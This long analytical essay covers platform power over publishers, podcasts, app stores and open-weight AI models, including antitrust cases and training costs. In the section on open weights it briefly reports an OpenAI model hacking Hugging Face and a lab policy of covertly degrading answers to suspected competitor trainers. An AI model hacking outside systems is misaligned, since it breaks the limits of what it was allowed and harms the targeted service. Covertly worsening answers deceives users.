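Facebook changed its terms more abruptly. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. LittleThings, a website that published uplifting stories, closed the following month. Its chief executive, Joe Speiser, said the change had eliminated roughly 75% of its unpaid visits. This is the company's own account of its failure, and it depended unusually heavily on Facebook. But the decline continued for other publishers. Data from the analytics company Chartbeat, published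 by the Reuters Institute in January 2025, showed that Facebook's referrals to news sites had fallen by 67% in two years.

Publishers had come to depend on Facebook, and they lost readers when it changed its feed, although no law or technical standard had forced them to use it. This is good evidence for the distribution view. It also fits Thompson's aggregation theory, because Facebook could replace one publisher's articles with another's, or with family photographs, without losing many users.

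### AI answers in search

When a search engine changes its ranking, the readers one site loses usually go to another. But an AI-written answer at the top of the results page can satisfy readers without sending them to any site. Google introduced such answers, called AI Overviews, to American users in May 2024.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches with a summary. Part of the difference in clicks on ordinary results may arise because Google tends to show summaries for questions that have short answers.

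Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat figures that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. News executives surveyed by the institute expected search traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years. AI summaries are one possible cause of the recorded fall, but the comparison also starts in November 2024, when the American presidential election may have raised news traffic.

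Google disagreed that websites as a whole were losing visits from search, saying in August 2025 that total clicks had been roughly stable over the previous year. It said some sites were losing visits while others, including forums, were gaining them. Google didn't publish the underlying data. Its statement is compatible with Chartbeat's figures, which cover only news.

Chatbots send news sites far fewer visits than the sites have lost from search. According to the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, ChatGPT sent news sites about 25 million visits in the first five months of 2025, about 25 times as many as in the same months of 2024. But monthly visits from search had fallen by roughly 600 million since their peak in mid-2024.

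Publishers had little bargaining power with Google. In 2025, a site could keep its text out of Google's summaries only by giving up the previews that encouraged people to click on its ordinary search results. A publisher could leave Google, but it would lose all its Google search traffic instead of some of it.

### Newsletters and podcasts

Writers with their own domains kept their archives when Facebook and Google sent them fewer readers. Those with mailing lists could still reach people directly. Email is an open standard, so a writer can move a newsletter from one company to another.

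Substack, founded in 2017, made it easy to charge for newsletters and keeps 10% of subscription revenue. It announced in March 2025 that it had passed 5 million paid subscriptions. Writers who leave can take their mailing lists with them, and some have. The technology newsletter Platformer moved in January 2024 to Ghost, an open-source service that charges a flat fee, because of a dispute over Substack's tolerance of Nazi newsletters.

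Writers' right to leave limits what Substack can charge. A writer with $200,000 a year in subscriptions pays Substack $20,000 and would have a strong reason to move if the fee doubled. But Substack also recommends newsletters to readers through its app and website. A new writer who finds most subscribers this way can take existing subscribers elsewhere but would lose that source of new ones. Over time, Substack could gain some of the power that Facebook had over publishers.

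Podcasts began with similar protection. A podcaster publishes a feed in an open format called RSS, and any app can use it to find new episodes. Apple's podcast directory, which opened in 2005, became the leading way to find shows, but it linked to files that podcasters stored elsewhere, and Apple took no share of their advertising revenue.

Spotify tried to change this by buying podcast companies and paying for exclusive shows. In 2020 it signed Joe Rogan, host of one of the world's most popular podcasts, and soon made his show exclusive to Spotify. The strategy was expensive and reduced the audience that advertisers could reach. Rogan's show returned to Apple and YouTube under a new contract in 2024.

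YouTube has changed podcasting more. It announced in early 2025 that more than a billion people a month watched or listened to podcasts there. Edison Research surveys from around that time found that about a third of weekly American podcast listeners used YouTube most, compared with about a quarter for Spotify and one in seven for Apple. YouTube stores the videos, recommends what to watch next and keeps 45% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos. A podcaster can publish the same episode through RSS but, unlike a newsletter writer with a list of email addresses, cannot take YouTube subscribers to another service.

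Spotify's attempt to make podcasts exclusive failed partly because the open RSS format left listeners and advertisers with good alternatives. The format did less to stop YouTube, which won listeners by adding video and recommendations that RSS apps mostly lacked.

### Translation on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no advertising or subscriptions, so researchers can use it to see who benefits from an AI tool when nobody is trying to profit from it. In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) studied what happened after Wikipedia's volunteers gained access to Google's neural machine translation in January 2019. The software drafts an article in another language, and an editor corrects the draft before publishing it.

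By August 2020, Google Translate supported 90 of the 132 language editions in the study. The researchers used the other 42 to estimate how many translated articles would have appeared without it. In the last six months of 2020, the average edition with the tool gained an extra 119 articles a month, an increase of 139% over its earlier output. Editors deleted a smaller proportion of translated articles than before, and each new article attracted about as many readers as earlier ones had.

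The largest editions gained more articles than smaller ones, even relative to their size. Editions in the top tenth by number of editors, articles or readers gained three to four times as many articles as medium-sized ones, and over ten times as many as the smallest. Differences in translation quality didn't explain the pattern. Zhu and Walker think small communities lacked the editors to check and improve the drafts, which makes editors a complementary asset in Teece's sense.

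The tool also made Wikipedia more dependent on English, whose share of source articles for translations rose from 68% to 81%. Yet the translations were spread more evenly across the receiving languages than before. This is consistent with the larger gains for big editions if many fairly large editions caught up with the few that had previously received the most translations.

Volunteers used some of the time they saved to correct the imbalance between biographies of men and women. Women were the subjects of 37% of the biographies they translated, about twice the proportion in English Wikipedia. But the number of articles about places in sub-Saharan Africa hardly increased, probably because there were fewer articles to translate and fewer local editors.

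The study compares language communities, so it can't show whether AI narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced editors within an edition. Its data also end before ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot can use an English article to answer a question in Punjabi, which helps the reader but may leave Punjabi Wikipedia with fewer visitors to recruit as editors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human visits to its pages had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier and attributed the decline partly to AI answers.

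## How fast control returned, and what weakened it

To compare how fast control returned in the four industries, the table below dates the same events in each, using the same rules. A cheap tool arrives when a product that does most of the production work goes on sale at a price one person or a small business can afford. Common use came some years later, but nobody has consistent figures for it. Distribution opens when newcomers can put their work in a leading store, or on the web, without a gatekeeper choosing it. A distributor passes half when it has most of the sales or traffic in its segment, such as paid music downloads. It puts pressure on sellers when it first uses its position to overrule them or to favor its own service over theirs.

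"About" marks an uncertain date. Games have two rows because PC owners can buy from many stores, while Apple limits American iPhone owners to its own store.

| Segment | Cheap tool | Open distribution | One distributor passes half | First pressure on sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music downloads | 1979 | about 2004 | 2003 (Apple) | 2006 |
| E-books | 1985 | 2007 | by 2009 (Amazon) | 2010 |
| PC games | 2009 | 2012 to 2017 | about 2010 (Valve) | in dispute |
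| iPhone games | 2009 | 2008 | 2008 (Apple) | 2011 |
| Web pages | about 1995 | about 1995 | about 2007 (Google) | 2008 |

Apple and Amazon gained power over the companies that sold through their online stores. Within a year of opening iTunes, Apple said it had about 70% of legal music downloads. In 2006 it held the major labels to 99 cents a song, although some wanted to charge more for hits. Amazon stopped selling the publisher Macmillan's books for several days in 2010 in a dispute over e-book prices. In 2011 Apple barred apps from linking to other ways of paying for digital content.

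The dates for Steam and Google are less certain. Valve doesn't publish Steam's market share, but trade estimates from around 2010 gave it between 50% and 70% of PC game downloads. Google passed half of American searches in about 2007. Its first pressure on other sites dates from 2008, when it began demoting rival shopping-comparison sites, according to a European Commission ruling.

| Years | Tool to half | Tool to pressure | Open distribution to half | Open distribution to pressure |
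|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music downloads | 24 | 27 | −1 | 2 |
| E-books | 22 to 24 | 25 | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| PC games | 1 | unknown | −7 to −2 | unknown |
| iPhone games | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Web pages | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 |

Pressure on sellers began anywhere from 2 to 27 years after the tool appeared, so there is no typical lag. The lag from the start of open distribution was 2 or 3 years for downloads, e-books and iPhone games, and 13 years for the web.

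The short lags partly reflect how distribution opened, not just a regular pattern. Apple and Amazon let newcomers into stores that already led their segments or soon would. Musicians and writers therefore went almost directly from needing a label or publisher to needing a store, without an open period in between. Only the web went a long time, about 12 years, without a dominant distributor.

Choosing other reasonable dates changes the lags. Counting CD Baby's website as open distribution moves the start date for music back to 1998 and lengthens its lag from two years to eight. Amazon tried to use its position in 2010, but Macmillan won that dispute. For self-published authors, a better date is late 2011, when Amazon began offering benefits in return for exclusivity, which makes the lag four years.

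Streaming doesn't fit the rule. No service has half the market, yet Spotify, with roughly 30% of recorded-music revenue, stopped paying for rarely played songs in 2024. A distributor can evidently dictate some terms with much less than half the market.

### How little four cases can prove

These four cases are famous, which may bias the answer. Suppose 20 cheap tools appeared over several decades, and control returned in 8 of the industries they affected. If large platforms made industries famous, a historian who picked the four best-known cases might find that control returned in all of them, when the true rate was 40%. A fair test would follow every tool that cut costs by some fixed amount in a given period, including the obscure ones.

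The internet also makes it hard to tell whether cheap tools led to reconcentration. Musicians and small publishers had such tools for about two decades, and no dominant new distributor appeared. Once people could buy songs and books as files, one store led each segment within about two years. That suggests the timing depended on the internet and had little to do with the tools. iTunes opened with songs from the major labels, so Apple would probably have led the download market even if nobody had recorded at home.

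The cases are not independent either. Apple appears in two rows of the table, and every distributor passed half between 2003 and 2010. Conditions in those years, such as investors' patience with unprofitable stores or weak antitrust enforcement, could have contributed to every case.

Some of the cases are also unfinished, because AI is still changing how many games and books come out and how people reach websites.

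### Two cases that turned out differently

Digital cameras and editing software made professional-looking photographs much cheaper from about 2000, but wedding and portrait photography remained a trade of small local businesses. More than half of American photographers work for themselves. Couples hire locally, judge photographers by their earlier pictures and pay them directly. In stock photography, the business of licensing ready-made pictures to advertisers and websites, one picture can serve customers anywhere, and a few large agencies came to dominate sales. Getty Images bought the low-priced online agency iStockphoto in 2006, announced lower royalty rates for many of its photographers in 2010, and agreed in 2025 to merge with its rival Shutterstock. Both groups of photographers had the same tools, so the difference most likely comes from how they reach customers.

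Desktop publishing did not give rise to a new distributor. After 1985, restaurants, churches, clubs and companies began to lay out their own menus, bulletins and brochures. They already knew their readers and could hand or mail them the pages, so they didn't need a store. Typesetters lost this work, and no platform later gained control of it. But most of these publishers weren't trying to reach strangers or earn money from the pages. Their experience supports the optimists' view of who gets to make things, but it is little guide to what happens when thousands of sellers compete for the same buyers.

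### Apple and Google in court

Epic Games sued Apple and Google in 2020 over their control of phone apps. It lost most of its claims against Apple, but in 2021 it won an order requiring Apple to let American developers link to other ways to pay. The order didn't mention fees. When Apple finally allowed the links in January 2024, it charged 27% on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). The rate was 12% for small developers and for subscriptions in their second year. Apple's standard fee inside apps was 30%, so a developer who paid the 27% plus 3% for card processing saved nothing by using a link.

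Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt on April 30, 2025, and barred it from charging any fees on purchases made through external links. That December, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told the judge to reconsider what Apple could charge (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*). Apple proposed rates of 5 to 15% in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments*). It can't charge a fee on these purchases until the judge approves a rate.

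The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027, according to its docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The Court agreed to consider only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text didn't mention the conduct. So if Apple won, it would still have to allow links, but it would have more freedom to charge for them.

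The fee on linked purchases is zero for now, down from 27%. Apple's *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026) calls this a temporary windfall and says developers are adding links to take advantage of it. Appfigures' *Should App Developers Switch to Web Payments?* (2025) estimates that Apple collected $28 billion in App Store fees in 2024, including $10 billion from the United States.

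Developers may not keep much of the commission Apple loses. AppleInsider describes a Morgan Stanley survey in which customers wanted a large discount to pay outside the App Store. A developer who offered that discount would earn about as much as on an App Store sale, before payment processing costs.

Developers have even less to gain from links on small purchases. Suppose a small developer sells an item for $4.99, and card processing on a linked sale costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American rate. The developer receives $4.24 through Apple's payment system, which takes 15%, and $4.55 through a link if Apple charges no fee. If Apple wins approval for its proposed 5% fee, the linked sale brings in $4.30. The developer would then earn less by using the link if more than about one buyer in 80 gave up at the extra step.

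Google lost its case more heavily. In December 2023 a jury found that it held an illegal monopoly over Android apps, and in October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered it to carry rival app stores inside Google Play. Google and Epic later proposed a milder settlement. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist who advised the court, doubted that the settlement would let competitors overcome Google's network effects soon enough, according to a report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, which left the original order in force.

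Rival stores appeared in the American version of Google Play on July 22. They can also offer Google Play's apps unless the developer opts out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*), so a new store doesn't have to start with an almost empty catalog. The technology writer John Gruber, whom Tsai also quotes, guesses that the largest developers will opt out.

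The rival app stores were hard to find at first. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an August 13 hearing at which Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps". The results included Walmart but no rival app store. Customers who found one had to press an extra button to install it. Donato ordered Google to fix both problems. The stores have been available for less than five months, too short a time to judge whether they can take a meaningful share of sales.

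Google also changed its fees on June 30, 2026. *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (Feng, 2026) describes a separate 5% charge for using Google's payment system, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports the rates for larger developers.

| Type of purchase | Old fee | New fee with Google's payment system | New fee with outside payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's first $1 million a year | 15% | 15% | 10% |
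| Subscriptions | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Other purchases, customers who installed the app after the change | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Other purchases, existing customers | 30% | 30% | 25% |

A small developer who keeps using Google's payment system pays the same as before. Using an outside payment system saves five percentage points, but the card processor in the example above would take almost nine points on a $4.99 item. Larger developers gain more as new customers replace old ones, and Google takes another five points off its fee if they join programs that set standards for their apps. Mobilegamer.biz's *Google Play opens up billing options and lowers store fees* gives an expected saving of around 5% for most large developers that take payments outside Google Play.

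In July, Google announced that it would start collecting its fee on outside payments in the United States on October 1, according to the law firm FKKS. So although Google lost on much more than Apple did, developers who send American customers to their own checkout owe a fee to Google but not to Apple.

### Europe, Steam and search

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. It requires Apple to allow rival app stores and to let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting those offers. Apple announced new terms that June, with total fees of up to 20% on purchases outside its store, so the law lowered Apple's fees but did not eliminate them.

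Apple also made rival stores easier to install, cutting the process from 15 steps to 6 in July 2025. Epic Games' *Apple's Improved 6-Step Install Flow* reports that about 65% of people who tried to install its store had previously given up, and that the change reduced this rate by 60%, which implies a new rate of about 26%. Epic is campaigning against Apple, but the size of the drop suggests that inconvenience alone had kept out many willing customers. The figures don't show how much those customers spent. In October 2026, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Apple to change its conduct after finding that it had misused its market power (*Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)*, 2026).

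The case against Valve has taken longer to reach trial. The game company Wolfire and two customers sued in April 2021, and a jury will hear the claims of game developers and publishers from May 17, 2027, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve is officially going to court*. Steam keys are codes that unlock a game on Steam, and developers can sell them elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege, among other claims, that Valve's rules on key prices stop other stores from competing.

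Price rules could matter a great deal. A developer who sells a game for $20 on Steam keeps $14 after the 30% fee. In a store with a 12% fee, the developer could charge $15.91 and still keep $14, and the lower price would give players a reason to switch. If the developer has to charge $20 everywhere, players save nothing by switching, however low the rival's fee is. Valve's head, Gabe Newell, denies that Steam is a monopoly and says customers have "enormous choice" (Carcasole, 2026, *Valve Boss Gabe Newell Says Players Have "Enormous Choice"*). Valve last changed its published fees in 2018, so the suit has had no visible effect on them.

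In the American search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google handled about 90% of American searches at the time. In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but let it keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. Google and the government appealed in early 2026.

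Google still had about 90% of search traffic worldwide at the end of 2025, according to the traffic tracker StatCounter. Even if Google lost market share, websites might not benefit much. A newspaper that loses visitors to Google's AI answers would benefit only if its readers moved to a search engine that sent them to its pages more often.

### What weakens a chokepoint

Sellers have more power when they can take their work elsewhere. Bloggers could leave Movable Type with their posts and web address, and developers who had not yet started their next game could threaten to leave Unity over its fee. But moving the work isn't enough if buyers don't follow. An e-book file is as easy to move as a blog post, but authors still depend on Amazon because most e-book readers shop there.

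Sellers who can contact buyers directly avoid this problem, as newsletter writers do with mailing lists. Direct contact also determines who gains from the Apple ruling. The maker of a popular game can send existing players to its own website, where they may buy items every month. Cheaper payment doesn't help an unknown developer find players, so it still needs the App Store.

A rival store weakens the leader only if enough buyers will use it. Epic Games reports that spending on other companies' PC games in its store rose 57% in 2025, but the total was still tiny next to Steam's. Epic's giveaways even helped Steam. While Epic was giving a game away, the number of people playing it on Steam rose by 40%, presumably because the giveaway drew attention to the game. Music streaming services can replace one another more easily, since most offer the same songs.

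Legal rules work better when they cover the ways a company can regain the power it gives up. The 2021 order made Apple allow links but let it charge for them, and Google at first allowed rival stores without making them easy to find. In both cases a judge had to intervene again. Judge Donato now wants monthly reports on Google's compliance, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

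Such rules also arrive slowly. In three of the five segments, a leading store was putting pressure on sellers within three years of newcomers gaining access. After suing, Epic waited nearly five years for links without a fee and nearly six for rival stores inside Google Play. The order against Google lasts only three years, and by then the rival stores will need enough customers to survive without it.

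## Do open-weight models resemble the earlier tools?

How useful the older industries are for predicting the course of AI depends on which part of them open-weight models resemble. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it for as long as it likes, whereas court orders expire. This makes the model safer to rely on than the Unity engine, whose maker tried to add a fee after developers had come to depend on it.

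### Two ways to draw the analogy

Open-weight models can be compared to game engines, and the companies that build products on them to small studios. The closest match is Godot, which developers can use and change for free, while closed models correspond to Unity and Unreal. If the comparison holds, a great many new AI products would appear, and most would earn almost nothing. Most developers would also use models from a few families, since a popular family attracts more add-ons and more workers who know it.

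In the other comparison, companies that release open weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, correspond to independent record labels, and the frontier labs correspond to the majors. Labels and musicians outside the majors release almost all new music but earn only about a third of the revenue, and the majors have bought or now distribute many of them. If the comparison holds, open-weight developers will have a larger share of use than of revenue, and larger companies will buy them or sell access to their models.

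Suppose that in 2028 open-weight models do half of all AI work, but every company that trains them is losing money. By the engine comparison, the models have succeeded, because thousands of product makers can use them cheaply. By the label comparison, the companies that train them are like independent labels that can't earn a living and will eventually stop making records.

The label comparison is weaker because the majors earn part of their income from old songs. Customers have little reason to choose a two-year-old AI model when a newer one is better, so a frontier lab has to keep winning customers with new releases. The cost of making the next version weakens the engine comparison.

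### What each view forecasts

The three views of cheap tools also lead to different forecasts for AI. In the table, a host is a company that runs models for customers, and a model router is a service that passes requests to many models through one interface.

| | Cheap tools spread success | Control returns through distribution | Audiences and quality costs concentrate markets |
|---|---|---|---|
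| Usage | Open-weight models gain share in all kinds of work | Open-weight models may gain share, but customers reach them through a few services | Open-weight models gain routine tasks, and a few leading models keep the hardest ones |
| Revenue | Spreads among many product makers and hosts | Moves to services that control access to customers | Stays with the labs that spend most on training, though their profits may be small |
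| Developers training leading models | More of them | Many or few, with little bargaining power | Few, even as the market grows |
| Companies building on models | More, and more of them succeed | More, with thin profits | More, but a few hits take most sales |
| Distribution | Many hosts compete and customers switch easily | One or a few cloud services, routers or apps pass half and worsen their terms | Can stay spread out |

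Distribution is the clearest test of which of the last two views is right. If three labs kept most of the revenue while customers could buy access from dozens of competing sellers, quality costs would explain the concentration better than a chokepoint would.

### What a download makes cheaper

According to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of what frontier labs charge per token (a small unit of text). A company that pays a lab $100,000 a month could therefore save at least $90,000 a month by switching, or about $1.1 million a year. Paying for one $500 million training run would take a year's savings from more than 460 such companies.

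Open-source software doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Volunteers can maintain a program like Godot because they mainly contribute their time, but training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity (Artzi 2026, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*). Training also poorly fits Benkler's conditions for volunteer production, because thousands of chips have to work closely together for weeks and the job doesn't divide easily into pieces that a volunteer could do in a free hour.

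Developers can save some of the cost through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. But this is getting harder, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. Developers used to be able to train their models on a closed model's complete answers, but for agents, the most valuable ingredients are the simulated environments they practice in and the prompts that set them tasks, and labs can keep both hidden. Alderson adds that distillation still requires a strong model to start from.

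Critics say that open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of closed ones. The evidence is disputed, but if the critics are right, open models depend on the closed labs continuing to spend. Home recording did not depend on the major labels in this way, since a musician with a Portastudio could have kept recording even if every major label had closed.

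### The cost of training a leading model

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, collects estimates of what OpenAI spent on training four of its models.

| Model | Release | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 to 5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60 to 100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million |

Grogan also cites an academic estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4.5, a leading model would cost about $2.4 billion to train by late 2026. This roughly matches Konwinski's claim in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, written in mid-2026, that the all-in cost of a new frontier model "reaches into the billions". All-in costs probably include failed experiments and salaries, which estimates for a single training run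 leave out.

These costs fit Sutton's explanation of why markets stay concentrated. A lab pays for training once, however many people use the model, and buyers mostly agree about which models are better at hard tasks. A given level of quality has become far cheaper. Interconnects mentions an argument that a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, beats the original ChatGPT. Yet the leading labs didn't cut their budgets when adequate models became cheap.

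But developers can improve quality without using more computing in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. GPT-5 used less computing in that stage than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better results from additional training afterward. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which raises the cost of every answer, much as better ingredients raise the cost of every restaurant meal. If more of the quality of AI comes from computing at the time of use, the market could, like the restaurant markets that Berry and Waldfogel studied, support more firms than training costs suggest.

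### When the tool helps build the next tool

AI models can write code and run experiments, so a lab may be able to use its best model to build a better one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. None of the four older industries had anything like it. PageMaker, for example, didn't help Aldus's programmers write the next version of PageMaker.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. But running time doesn't measure results, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects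 limited computing power and the tasks that agents do badly to slow the overall pace. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published a second report in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | Tasks agents completed, March | Tasks agents completed, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
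| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to give the agents, so the agents themselves may have improved less than these figures suggest. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

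The best evidence that one model is helping to build the next comes from OpenAI's interviews with its researchers. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training.

In October, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

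On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. He was speaking about a period in which Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he didn't claim the process runs without people.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, since Argon was the first of those four models. AI may have helped Google finish and release models faster without yet speeding up research as a whole, or its contribution may have grown after the October assessment. Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to emphasize rapid progress, so the formal assessment is better evidence for the period it covers.

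The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance explained most of the increase. METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

Suppose a lab is a year ahead of an open-weight developer, and both have been improving at the same speed. If only the lab starts improving 1.9 times as fast, its lead after a year will be 1.9 years of progress at the old speed. If both speed up that much, the difference in ability will stay the same, but the open-weight developer will need only about six months to reach the level the lab is at now.

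Open-weight developers can also speed up by using their own agents or renting a lab's, but renting is expensive. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Rivals have to pay those prices, unlike OpenAI. A lab can also use a new model before anyone else and set rules for its customers. In mid-2026, as Konwinski recounts, Anthropic introduced a policy that could worsen a model's responses, without telling users, if they appeared to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it.

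### Who pays for open weights

Few companies can expect to recover billions of dollars by giving a model away. Interconnects attributes most open releases to hope, principle or generosity, although a popular free model can also bring a young company attention and investment.

The usual business argument for releasing model weights concerns complements, which are products that people use together. A company that makes one free may sell more of the other. Google gave away the Android phone system, for example, partly to keep people using its search engine. Meta could similarly benefit if free models improved the products around its advertising business, but giving models away is harder to justify when a competitive one costs billions. In 2026 Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

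Nvidia has a stronger motive, because it sells the chips that most models run on. Artzi suggests that Nvidia also gains when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. It therefore has a reason to keep funding open models even if they never make money.

Developers can charge for convenience as well. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai sell popular coding subscriptions based on models that anyone can download, because most customers would rather pay than set up the software. But other companies can host the same models without paying to train them, which limits what the developers can charge.

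Chinese companies have become the main suppliers of leading open-weight models. Alderson generally ranks models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai ahead of Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks Chinese industrial policy probably supports these companies but says outsiders can't tell how much. If the state does pay part of the cost, the companies could keep releasing models for years without making a profit, but the supply would also depend on the government's decisions.

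Several developers have already made their models less open. Alibaba increasingly offers new models first through its own paid service and has kept some versions there permanently. The license for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Mistral, a French developer, has restricted some commercial uses. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its license more permissive.

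### When openness pays

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why a developer might become less open and then more open again. The developer sets a license fee and a level of openness, η (eta). A deployer then chooses Q, the amount of effort it puts into adapting the model for a product. Openness makes that effort cheaper:

cost of adaptation = cQ² / (1 + η)

Here c is a constant. The more the deployer adapts the model, the more people use the product, and the more both companies earn.

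In the next period, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee. The tools and information that the first developer published also make the rival's model easier to adapt. But the deployer has gained experience with the first model, and k measures how much that experience saves. If both developers now charge the same fee, the deployer stays with the first one only when

kQ ≥ η

The deployer will stay only if its experience saves it at least as much as the published information would save it after switching. A low fee encourages more use and therefore more experience, so the developer can be more open without losing the customer.

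The table uses the values from one of the illustrations by Xu and colleagues, in which the highest possible openness is 1.5.

| Strength of learning, k | Most profitable strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Model the deployer uses next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | The rival's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | The first developer's |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | The first developer's |

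When experience is worth little, the developer can't keep the customer cheaply, so it makes the model fully open and charges a high fee while it can. When experience is worth more, the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. When experience is worth more still, the developer can keep the model fairly open and charge a low fee, which builds enough experience to keep the customer.

A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. In the last row, the developer would be unable to keep the customer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer would put in 42% less effort in the first period and only 4% more in the second. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later gain, as it does here. The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience to another model.

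This explanation fits Alibaba's mix of free weights and paid hosting. It fits a fully downloadable model less well, because the equations assume that the developer controls the price of using its model, while in practice other hosts can undercut it. The equations also leave out the cost of research and assume that competing models are equally capable, so they can't explain why a developer would stop training new models.

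### If the supply stopped

Existing open models would still limit what frontier labs could charge for the tasks those models do well. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when a closed model does it and $7 when an open model does it less well, and the open model costs the customer 10 cents. The customer gains $6.90 from the open model, so the lab can charge at most $3.10. If closed models improve until their work is worth $15 while the open model stays the same, the lab can charge up to $8.10.

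Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which force pharmaceutical companies to develop new treatments to charge high prices. If new open models stopped appearing, the existing ones would still be useful, but they would hold down prices for a shrinking share of the work. Alderson worries that a few Western labs and one or two Chinese ones, perhaps merged by the state, could then raise prices without much fear of losing customers.

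A government could also cut off the supply of open-weight models. The American debate about restricting them became more urgent in July 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face and new Chinese open models appeared to close much of the gap with the leading closed ones. Supporters of restrictions argue that a closed model's owner can maintain safeguards and take responsibility for harm. Hugging Face, for instance, could seek compensation from OpenAI. Opponents answer that open weights keep power from concentrating and let outside researchers study the models.

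Artzi accepts that the security concerns are valid but thinks self-interest drives much of the debate. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia and Hugging Face profit from open models, and academics, including Artzi, need them for research.

A US ban on publishing weights wouldn't stop Chinese developers. A ban on using Chinese weights would be hard to enforce against individuals who already had copies, but large companies would probably obey it. They would then have to choose between weaker American open models and closed models. That outcome would resemble Wu's Cycle, in which government helps established companies close an industry.

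Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a shared research center with enough computing power to work on frontier models. The center could sustain the supply of open models without a business reason or Chinese support, but Konwinski concedes its budget would not match those of the largest labs.

### Are models becoming a commodity?

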